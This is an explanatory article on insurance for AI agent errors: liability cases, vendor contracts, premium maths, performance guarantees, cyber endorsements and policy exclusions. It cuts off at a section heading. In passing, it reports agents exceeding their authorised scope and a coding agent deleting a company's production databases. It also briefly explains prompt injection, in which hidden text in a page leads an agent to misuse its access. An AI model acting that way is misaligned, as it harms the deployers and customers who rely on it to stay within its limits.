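# Insurance for AI agent errors and its effect on how much autonomy agents are given

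## Insurance and the cost of an AI agent's mistake

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, as well as producing text. Insurance for AI agent errors pays part of the cost when one of those actions goes wrong. The usual buyer is the deployer, the firm that puts an agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built the underlying model. The market is young and pulls in two directions: some insurers sell cover written for these losses, while others have begun to strike AI out of ordinary business policies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe both developments and argue for a much larger market in cover. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, so the argument comes from an interested party.)

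Either the price or the conditions of insurance could change how much a firm lets its AI agents do without human approval. Whether this happens, and whether it gives agents more autonomy or less, is disputed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small case shows how an error can lead to a bill. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices offered after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply included a link to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip.

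Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, Moffatt did not accept it, and the dispute went to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. It requires that the speaker owed the listener a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the listener reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and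 called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link did not change this, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

Air Canada also pointed to the terms of its tariff but never filed the relevant pages, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. A firm that filed its terms might have done better.

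The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The fares and taxes itemised in the decision give damages of $670.88, but two $10 errors reduced the damages by $20.

In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed automated tools. The chatbot was not an agent in the strict sense, because it only produced text, and a human bought the tickets. If it had been allowed to issue refunds, it could have paid the money out before anyone at the airline knew of the mistake.

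The deployer's position seems no easier when an agent does act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an order placed by an agent within its scope binds the deployer, citing American and Indian statutes that recognise contracts formed electronically. It is also increasingly hard for a deployer to plead surprise when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that after so many published incidents, a deployer knows or ought to know that this can happen.

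### Who ends up paying

If Moffatt had given up, as plenty of customers presumably do, the customer would have paid for the error. *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026) describes an automated email from a major airline that confirmed the wrong rebooking. After a 40-minute hold, a representative disowned the email, saying that AI sends those emails. Amrish Singh, who runs an insurance software company, told Hinton that the error was plainly the airline's risk.

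A customer who pursues a claim will usually pursue it against the deployer, but the company that supplied the AI may also be liable. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed against Workday, the vendor of an AI screening tool, on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent (Mobley v. Workday).

The contract between deployer and vendor mostly determines who pays for an agent's mistake. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently shift responsibility for correctness, safety and legal compliance onto the user. Replit's terms require users to indemnify the company (cover its losses) for any damage that results from their use of the platform. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

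Business customers can negotiate, but they start from similar terms. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, showing that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability while only 38 percent cap the customer's. Vendor caps are also common in online software contracts, where 81 percent have them. But only 17 percent of the AI contracts promise that the product will perform as its documentation describes, compared with 42 percent of the ordinary software contracts.

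A customer can pay for better terms. *Contracting around AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that more expensive enterprise plans come with higher liability caps. The National Law Review describes "supercaps", which are multiples of the general cap that apply to chosen harms such as data breaches. The deployer bears any loss above the cap, so if a vendor's liability is capped at $50,000 and its agent's error costs $400,000, the deployer is left with $350,000.

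*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The usual contract only partly meets this standard. The deployer decides what the agent may access and who checks its work, so it should bear the cost of bad decisions. But the deployer cannot repair a defect in the model, and the vendor that could has little money at stake.

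An agent's mistake can cost its deployer money in two ways, which insurers treat separately. The first is the firm's own loss, called first-party loss, which includes the cost of restoring data and the business lost in the meantime, even if nobody sues. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with an incident from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. The second is liability, which is what the firm owes to people outside it, including the legal fees for contesting a claim. Moffatt's $812.02 was liability. A single error can produce both, and a policy that covers one may not cover the other. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a recent policy that covers both.

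### How a policy works

The deployer pays a premium for a set period of cover, usually a year, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a limit. The deployer pays the first part of each covered loss, up to an amount called the retention or deductible. With a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $5 million, the deployer would pay $25,000 of a covered $100,000 loss and the insurer would pay $75,000. The insurer would have paid nothing toward Moffatt's award because it was smaller than the retention.

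If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers and each loses $650.88, the total is about $6.5 million. If the policy treats these as 10,000 separate losses, with a $25,000 retention on each, the airline pays for everything. If it treats them as one loss, the insurer pays its full $5 million and the airline pays about $1.5 million. Insurers write aggregation clauses to specify when losses count as one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and they suggest that AI policies should specify whether similar false outputs from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

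Exclusions remove kinds of loss from a policy. Conditions are duties that the policyholder must keep up, such as reporting a loss promptly or leaving a safeguard switched on, and a policyholder that breaches one can lose its cover. OpenAI sets a similar condition on the indemnity it gives business customers for its models' output. Treude points out that a customer loses the indemnity by disabling or ignoring the relevant safety features.

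Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses. They need it most when one cause could bring claims from many policyholders at once. This is a concern with AI agents because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite.

How much should the deployer pay for all this? The textbook starting point, in OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, is that premiums must cover claims, expenses and profit. Suppose that expenses take 30 cents of each premium dollar and profit takes 10. That leaves 60 cents for claims, and 60 percent is then the insurer's target loss ratio, the share of premiums that it plans to pay out. It follows that

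premium = expected claims / target loss ratio

Expected claims are the chance of a loss multiplied by its average size. A deployer with a 1-in-50 chance each year of a loss that costs the insurer $200,000 on average has expected annual claims of $4,000. The premium is $4,000 / 0.60, or about $6,667. The premium doubles if the chance of a loss doubles.

A target loss ratio of 60 percent is close to what insurers see in practice. The rating agency AM Best put the loss ratio of American cyber insurance at 53 percent for 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

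The formula's accuracy depends on the forecast of claims in its numerator, and errors in that forecast do not cancel out. Guessing too low raises the share of the premium spent on claims by more than guessing too high by the same amount lowers it. Venezian calculates in *A Note on the Gap Between Target and Expected Underwriting Profit Margins* that if an insurer's forecasts are right on average but typically miss by 30 percent, its underwriting profit margin will be about nine percentage points below its target. AI agents are a new risk with few past claims to learn from, so insurers have a reason to charge extra or decline to cover them.

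### Autonomy and its price

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and someone at the firm sets it. An airline might let its refund agent only read bookings, or also change them. It might cap each refund at $100, at $5,000, or not at all. It might require an employee to approve every refund, only large ones, or none. Looser settings save labour but increase the damage that one bad decision can do.

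Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and on what terms, have reason to ask about these autonomy settings. Trout and colleagues propose questions for them to ask, including whether the system recommends actions or executes them and how much human oversight there is. Their version of the premium formula multiplies expected losses by a factor for the system's specifications, and an autonomy setting could affect the price through that factor.

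If the premium depended on the agent's safeguards, the firm would pay more when it removed one and less when it restored one. Insurers already do something similar in other fields. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 percent for good security in cyber insurance, and differences of up to about 40 percent between nuclear plants based on engineers' safety reports. A 25 percent discount on the premium of $6,667 would save the airline about $1,667 a year. The airline would weigh that saving against the wages of whoever approves the refunds, so the size of the discount matters as much as whether one is offered.

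Moral hazard, an old problem in insurance, is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. An airline with full cover for mistaken refunds has less reason to keep paying an employee to check refunds. Insurers set a retention, the part of a loss the airline pays itself, partly to keep some of the airline's own money at stake.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier firms to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If careful and careless deployers face the same premium, the careful ones find it a bad deal and drop out. Average claims among the remaining customers then rise, and the insurer has to raise the premium.

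One view is that insurance makes firms more careful about what they delegate to AI agents. An insurer loses money when an agent it covers errs, so it has a motive to inspect the deployer's controls, charge more if they are weak and refuse the worst applicants. Trout and colleagues hold a version of this view.

Sceptics reply that insurance changes little, or that it encourages delegation. It may change little because the insurer may be unable to observe the agent's settings, and because the premium discount may be small compared with the labour saved. It may encourage delegation by removing a fear that was holding firms back. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, some 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. Trout and colleagues count removing that fear as a benefit of insurance, but it is also a way for insurance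 to increase the autonomy agents are given.

Some argue that private insurance cannot cover the most severe losses without public rules, even if it can cover errors involving refunds and databases. A firm that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, and Trout and colleagues consider losses above roughly $50 billion nearly uninsurable by private markets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and favors a narrow, strict legal duty to insure over a broad, permissive one.

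## Policies that cover AI agent errors

Affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI losses, predates today's AI agents. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, issued its first AI policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since 2024, other insurers have added AI clauses to their cyber policies, and start-ups have begun to sell separate AI liability policies. These products differ most in their triggers, the events that oblige the insurer to pay. A deployer with a $25 million limit receives nothing for a loss that does not meet the trigger.

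### Performance guarantees

Munich Re's product, aiSure, backs an AI vendor's promise to its customers. A vendor might guarantee that its model will catch at least 99 percent of fraudulent transactions. If the model catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the customer's losses. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* also describes a version for lawsuits alleging discrimination by a model and another for firms that build their own models, such as a carmaker that uses AI for final inspection.

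A customer can collect on a performance guarantee without proving fault. The buyer of a guaranteed model only has to show that the model missed its target, whereas Moffatt had to persuade a tribunal that Air Canada had been negligent. In February 2026 the Bermudian insurer Mosaic began offering aiSure guarantees to AI developers and vendors. Souter (2026) reports in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that this cover requires no allegation of negligence.

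Mosaic sets the target separately for each model. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, gave two examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A quality-control system might have to find 95 percent of defects, and a valuation model might have to come within 10 percent of a property's sale price. The policy states the target, and Mosaic checks whether the model met it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

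A guarantee can also use a person as the baseline. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. Munich Re pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This standard is attractive to a firm deciding whether to remove a person from a task, though the firm and the insurer could argue at length about what the person would have done.

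Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists outages, data breaches and negligent deployment among the losses that Mosaic's guarantee leaves to the vendor's other policies. Negligent deployment matters for autonomy because a firm can give an accurate agent far more access than its job requires. If the agent does damage with that access, the model may still have met its target all year.

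Guarantees suit agents with narrow jobs. A fraud model's answer is either right or wrong, and the bank eventually finds out which. Generative models often have no single correct output, so Munich Re wants the test tied to one specified task, with limits on what users may ask and a clear definition of a false answer. An agent that approves or refuses refunds could probably meet these requirements, but an assistant with an email account, a browser and a company credit card probably could not, because nobody could specify in advance what a year of correct work would look like.

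Deployers that build on someone else's model face a further difficulty, because the developer can change it. If Munich Re detects or expects a serious decline in the underlying model, it may pause the guarantee, adjust the target or change the fee. A deployer could therefore lose its cover just as errors become more likely. If it heard about the pause in time, it would have a good reason to put an employee back in charge of approvals.

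Armilla, a Toronto start-up, sells a similar guarantee, which it calls a warranty. The broker One80 Intermediaries published sample terms in its *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024). The insured party is the firm that buys the AI model. It pays 3 to 5 percent of its subscription price for coverage, with no deductible, and can recover at most the model's annual cost. Armilla must first assess the model, for a fee of $10,000 to $20,000 that several customers of the same model can share.

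Suppose that an airline pays $200,000 a year for a refund agent. The warranty would cost it $6,000 to $10,000, plus any share of the assessment fee. At the 60 percent target loss ratio used earlier, that premium would pay for expected claims of $3,600 to $6,000 a year, which is equivalent to one full refund every 33 to 56 years. (Armilla's real target is not public, so this is only a guide to what the price implies.)

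The warranty is closer to a money-back guarantee than to liability insurance. If the agent sent $400,000 to the wrong people, the airline could recover no more than $200,000, and would first have to notify the vendor and allow it time to fix the problem. The sample warranty also excludes failures caused by cyberattacks or adversarial attacks, use outside the vendor's terms, and changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance. If a fraudster tricked the agent into paying refunds, the exclusion for attacks would apply.

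### How an accuracy trigger works

Armilla also sells liability insurance. When it launched, a single mistake was not enough for a payout, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article. The insurer had to judge that the AI had performed below initial expectations, for example by giving correct information 85 percent of the time after starting at 95 percent. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, though one wrong answer to Jake Moffatt would not have established that.

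A ten-point fall in accuracy could have either of two causes, which slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a storm cancels hundreds of flights and the refund agent has to handle complicated group bookings that were rare in testing. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the airline rewrote its refund policy and nobody updated the agent.

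Suppose an airline's agent decides 10,000 refund requests a year, with an agreed accuracy of 95 percent. Each wrong decision costs a customer $300, and every affected customer claims. At 95 percent accuracy, the agent makes 500 errors, which cost $150,000. The airline pays the full amount because both sides expected these errors. At 85 percent, the agent makes 1,500 errors, which cost $450,000, and the trigger is met.

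It is less obvious how much the insurer then owes. It might owe for all 1,500 errors, or only for the 1,000 beyond the expected 500. Munich Re's descriptions of aiSure fit either reading. Its white paper states that once a model underperforms, the insurance will cover the damage incurred, which suggests the full $450,000. Elsewhere Munich Re describes the trigger as "unexpected errors", which suggests $300,000. Nobody can point to the particular 1,000 refunds that were unexpected, so an insurer using the narrower reading would need a formula, such as

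covered share = (agreed accuracy − observed accuracy) / (1 − observed accuracy)

Here the covered share is (0.95 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or two-thirds. If the agreed accuracy were 100 percent, the covered share would always be 1 and the two readings would give the same result. Munich Re has insured a 100 percent guarantee for detecting faults in solar panels, according to notes to an episode of the podcast Data Science Conversations.

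The table shows how both readings apply to four possible years. The calculations treat all of a year's errors as one loss, with a $25,000 retention and a limit too high to affect the results.

| What happens during the year | Customers' claims | Insurer pays if it owes for all errors | Insurer pays if it owes only for extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at 95%; 500 errors cost $300 each | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
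| Accuracy stays at 95%, but one of the 500 errors costs $400,000 | $549,700 | $0 | $0 |
| Accuracy falls to 85%; 1,500 errors cost $300 each | $450,000 | $425,000 | $275,000 |
| Accuracy falls to 85%, but only one affected customer in five claims | $90,000 | $65,000 | $35,000 |

The insurer pays nothing in the year with the largest loss. An accuracy figure counts errors but does not measure their size, and autonomy mostly affects their size. If the airline raises the agent's refund cap from $100 to $5,000, the agent's accuracy may not change, but its worst mistake becomes fifty times as expensive. Munich Re acknowledges this limitation and describes aiSure as suited to frequent, low-severity errors.

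The result also depends on who checks the agent's work, and how often. If the airline reviews only 20 decisions and finds 3 wrong, the observed accuracy is 85 percent, but an agent whose true accuracy was still 95 percent would do that badly about one time in 13 by luck. If the airline reviews 200 decisions and finds 30 wrong, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The measurement period also matters, because an agent that drops to 85 percent for one month and stays at 95 percent for the other eleven has an annual average of about 94.2 percent. It barely misses the yearly target, even if the bad month angered many customers. A deployer would want the policy to specify both the sample and the period in advance.

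### AI clauses in cyber and professional policies

Many firms would rather extend an existing policy than buy another. Insurers extend a policy by adding an endorsement, a clause that changes its terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) catalogues 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions that bear on AI. It dates the generative AI endorsement of AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, to October 2024. Coalition, a cyber insurance specialist, has included AI in its basic policy since 2025.

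Since 2021, Google Cloud has worked with insurers to offer cyber cover to its customers. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re now take part, and the programme added an AI endorsement in May 2025. Leung and colleagues found no individual AI losses named in the programme's public materials, so they classed its cover for each kind of loss as unclear, even though it advertises AI insurance.

Insurers introduced more endorsements in 2026. The cyber insurer Cowbell launched Prime One for American firms with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell describes it as a cyber policy with affirmative cover for AI incidents. In September, the insurer CFC added named AI cover to its intellectual property policy as part of changes it had announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

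Cyber policies fit agent errors poorly because they are usually triggered by a hack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that AI agents have raised new questions about it. If an agent deletes a database using a password the firm gave it, the damage looks the same as after an attack even though nobody broke in.

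Prompt injection is an even harder case. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Leung and colleagues give it as an example of a case where policy wording is contested, since a cyber policy may require "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The attacker never logs in, and instead benefits from what the agent does with its own authorised access.

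Professional liability policies for technology companies, called technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) policies, cover mistakes even when no hack is involved. But they can include a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss, that leaves very little coverage for AI. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a general policy covering up to $5 million might have a $25,000 sublimit for AI. A deployer that looks only at the overall limit could badly overestimate its protection.

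Chaucer, a Lloyd's of London insurer, has tried to settle some of these disputes in advance. In February 2026 it joined with Armilla to sell Vanguard AI, which pairs cyber and tech E&O cover from Chaucer with a separate AI liability policy. Business Insurance's *Product combines coverage to target cyber, tech and AI-related liabilities* gives the limits as $10 million for cyber losses and at least $25 million for AI. The AI policy covers losses from model behaviour or agent actions when no cyber event has occurred, and agreed guidelines allocate claims between the two policies. This should keep two insurers from each insisting that the other pay. Whether prompt injection is a cyber event remains an open question, but the answer matters less to a customer with both policies.

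*What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that found most of the risk from agents still falls under policies that insurers never designed for autonomous systems.

### Stand-alone AI liability policies

Armilla, which launched its AI liability policy in April 2025, is a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the risk. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists "AI Agent Mistakes" among the covered losses, including incorrect decisions and failures to escalate a problem. It also lists claims over inaccurate or defamatory outputs, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property, and the legal costs and fines from some regulatory investigations.

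Armilla's list does not include the policyholder's own losses. If a coding agent deletes a company's databases, as happened to PocketOS, the customers' claims might be covered, but the cost of restoring the data is not on the list. Armilla offers up to $25 million in total per policyholder but only $5 million per model, so a firm that runs every agent on the same model could be limited to $5 million, depending on what the policy counts as a model.

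It is unclear whether a single mistake now triggers payment. In its January announcement, Armilla (2026) describes the cover as "all risks" and refers to hallucination and inaccuracy as well as measurable underperformance. In one of its current examples, the insurer pays for a procurement agent's misplaced orders after the agent's order accuracy falls below an agreed figure. In another, a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy, customers bring a class action, and the insurer pays, with no accuracy figure mentioned. Armilla notes that the examples are illustrative and that cover depends on the policy wording. A deployer worried about one very expensive action should confirm before buying whether a single mistake is covered.

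The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, and bases its prices on how safe the system is. The policies are meant for both agent vendors and their customers. Fortune's examples of possible claims include a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Leung and colleagues list AIUC's coverage limit as $50 million, twice Armilla's.

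Other stand-alone products serve particular buyers. HSB, a Munich Re company, introduced AI liability cover for small and midsize businesses in March 2026. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes it as protection from lawsuits over the use of AI, sold through agents and brokers. Testudo began insuring AI liability in January 2026 with backing from Lloyd's. Apollo, which runs a Lloyd's syndicate (a group of investors that insures risks together), covers autonomous systems. In March 2026 it announced a programme with the broker Marsh for Uber's autonomous vehicles.

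Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, such as hallucination and stolen data, and checked how many each seller publicly claims to cover. AIUC claimed the most, with 44, compared with 41 for Coalition, 30 for Armilla, 22 for Testudo and 12 for Munich Re's aiSure, the oldest of the group. A threat counted as covered if a product page named it, so these figures reflect what sellers advertise as much as what their policies cover. Leung and colleagues expect counts based on the actual policy wordings to be substantially lower.

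They also found that no product explicitly covered losses from employees who use AI tools without permission, and that few addressed attacks that run up a firm's AI bill. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a newer policy that does address such attacks. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027, and pays for usage charges run up by thieves who use stolen credentials or by agents stuck in loops.

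Cowbell's trigger is an "AI Incident" rather than an accuracy target, and a single event can be enough. An incident occurs when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data without authorisation, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or fails to stay within established controls. Manipulation by an attacker, model drift and algorithmic discrimination can also count. The deployer's own covered losses include the cost of investigating and recovering from the incident and correcting the output.

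Several parts of this definition depend on whether the agent kept within limits the deployer set, which could affect how much autonomy is worth giving it. Take two airlines that each lose $50,000 when an agent issues mistaken refunds. The first requires an employee to approve any refund above $1,000, and its agent skipped the approval. The second requires no approvals and sets no cap. The first airline has a clear claim, because Cowbell covers money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. At the second airline, nobody manipulated the agent, no approval was missing and no control failed. The refunds may still be an AI Incident, since the agent's output was inaccurate, but it is doubtful that the cover for lost funds applies.

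If the final wording follows this summary, the policy will be worth more to a firm that restricts its agents, even at the same premium. A deployer could easily miss this without reading the definitions closely. But Cowbell describes its list of covered costs as incomplete, so another part of the policy might cover the second airline.

The table gives the main terms that sellers have made public. The entries for AIUC come from Leung and colleagues and Fortune.

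| Product | Highest limit | Who carries the risk | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | 15 million euros or dollars | Mosaic underwrites, with technical support from Munich Re | AI developers and vendors |
| Armilla warranty (2024 terms) | One year's cost of the model | Insurers and reinsurers including Chaucer and Greenlight Re | Firms that buy an assessed model |
| Armilla AI liability | $25 million per firm, $5 million per model | Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex | Developers and deployers, through brokers in the US and Canada |
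| AIUC | $50 million | Insurers at Lloyd's | Vendors of agents and their customers |
| Cowbell Prime One | $10 million | Not stated in the launch announcement | US firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Cowbell AI liability (from January 2027) | None announced | None announced | US businesses that deploy agents |

Only the 2024 warranty has a published price. Sellers of the liability policies explain what affects the premium but do not give a rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether a firm would save $500 or $50,000 by restoring a human approval step.

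New sellers keep entering the market. Klaimee promises liability insurance, a risk evaluation and certification in under 24 hours. Mount, another start-up, tests customers' agents by attacking them as part of its insurance service, according to its launch notice on the site of its investor, Y Combinator. Harbor, a San Francisco company, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding and a plan to help firms with the risks of deploying agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). AIUC has raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*. These sums show that investors expect a market, but they don't measure premiums from customers or money set aside for claims.

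### Customers and paid claims

At least one named company has an insurance policy in force for its agents. ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it was the first to go live with insurance backed by AIUC-1. Its technology powers more than three million voice agents for other businesses, but the announcement does not establish that all of them are insured.

Performance guarantees have more named customers, though most of them use conventional prediction models. Munich Re lists SeismicAI, whose earthquake warning system comes with a guarantee. MKIII, which sells a loan-decision model to credit unions, appears in both Armilla's and Munich Re's marketing, so adding the two companies' named customers together would count it twice.

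Evidence of demand is easier to find than evidence of sales. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* cites an October 2025 Geneva Association survey in which nine in ten of 600 corporate insurance buyers indicated a need for generative AI cover. The Geneva Association is a research body funded by insurers, and respondents could express a need without committing to buy. Stronger evidence is that large companies now ask AI vendors for proof of insurance before signing a contract, although this claim also comes from Armilla, which sells such insurance.

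A vendor that needs a certificate of insurance to close a sale has reason to look for the cheapest policy that satisfies the customer's procurement department, and may not care much about what triggers coverage. But the customer may treat the certificate as a sign that the agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The figure covers AI risks in general and does not show how many of the losses came from agents or how many an insurer paid for.

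There is almost no public information on paid claims. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that performance guarantees already have a claims history, which is plausible for a product first sold in 2018, but he gave no number or amount. Armilla, AIUC and Cowbell do not appear to publish how many AI policies they have sold, what limits their customers chose or what they have paid out. The $25 million and $50 million in their announcements are the most a customer can buy, and typical purchases may be far smaller. There is also no public example of one of these insurers paying, or refusing to pay, for the action of a named company's AI agent, so the policies' triggers remain largely untested.

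## AI exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most firms have not bought a policy written for AI and rely on their ordinary business insurance. If an ordinary policy neither mentions nor excludes AI losses, it may still cover them, which insurers call silent cover. For instance, an accountant's professional liability policy might pay when an AI agent miscalculates a client's tax, because nothing in the policy requires a person to have made the mistake. The law firm Fenwick reports that AI losses have historically been handled this way, but that insurers are now replacing silent cover with explicit cover or, more often, exclusions.

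Insurers dislike silent cover because they never charged for it. Suppose an insurer sells a policy for $10,000 and expects to spend $6,000 on claims and $3,000 on expenses. If the customer's agents add $1,500 in expected claims, the insurer's expected costs rise to $10,500 and it loses $500 on average. It could raise the premium, but the $1,500 is hard to estimate from so few past claims. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) also raises the concern that many customers depend on the same few developers.

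Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Businesses successfully argued that older policies covered cyberattacks because those policies did not exclude them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers then removed cyber losses from standard policies and sold separate cover for them.

Joe Lam, who helped write a set of standard AI exclusions, defends them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He argues that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. On this view, an exclusion lets a firm keep the rest of its policy by giving up its AI cover.

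John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Doyle also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer added that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in cover being available. But Studer's point seems right, because once agents do much of a firm's office work, excluding AI comes close to excluding that work from cover.

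### Narrow and broad wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language for American insurers. PYMNTS cites an estimate that roughly 82 percent of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, for use from January 2026. They amend general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

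The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury claims. CG 35 08 excludes the bodily injury and property damage claims from coverage for products sold and jobs completed. An insurer can use any of these forms or none.

How much coverage these exclusions remove depends partly on how they define generative AI. CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and able to create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model can write text and code, so it meets this definition even if the harm came from an action such as deleting a file. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* describes CG 40 47 as applying to claims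 arising from generative AI outputs. A policyholder might argue that a deletion is not an output, but that argument looks weak because a language model acts by writing commands.

The other important phrase is "arising out of". American courts often read it as requiring only a loose causal link, although some read it more strictly when it appears in an exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

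In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, introduced a much broader clause, known as an "absolute" exclusion, for professional liability, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for policyholders, quotes it as excluding claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Because the exclusion applies to alleged use, a firm might lose its cover, including the money for its defense, if an employee deletes a file and the client wrongly blames the firm's AI agent.

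Berkley defines AI as "any machine-based system" that draws inferences to pursue an objective. The definition covers the loan-scoring and fraud models that banks used long before chatbots. The exclusion also applies to a firm's statements about AI and, according to Insurance Journal, its policies and procedures for AI. If a client sued a firm for supervising its agent badly, the exclusion would therefore apply to both the agent and the supervision.

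Some clauses fall between these extremes. Haynes Boone, a law firm, quotes one from an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". The wording is as broad as Berkley's, but limiting it to use by the insured helps a firm whose supplier used the AI, though not one that deployed the agent itself.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use exclusions for AI liabilities. AIG told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Approval would let AIG use them later. Great American does not appear to have publicly explained its intentions, and Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for comment in July 2026.

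### From a filing to a policy

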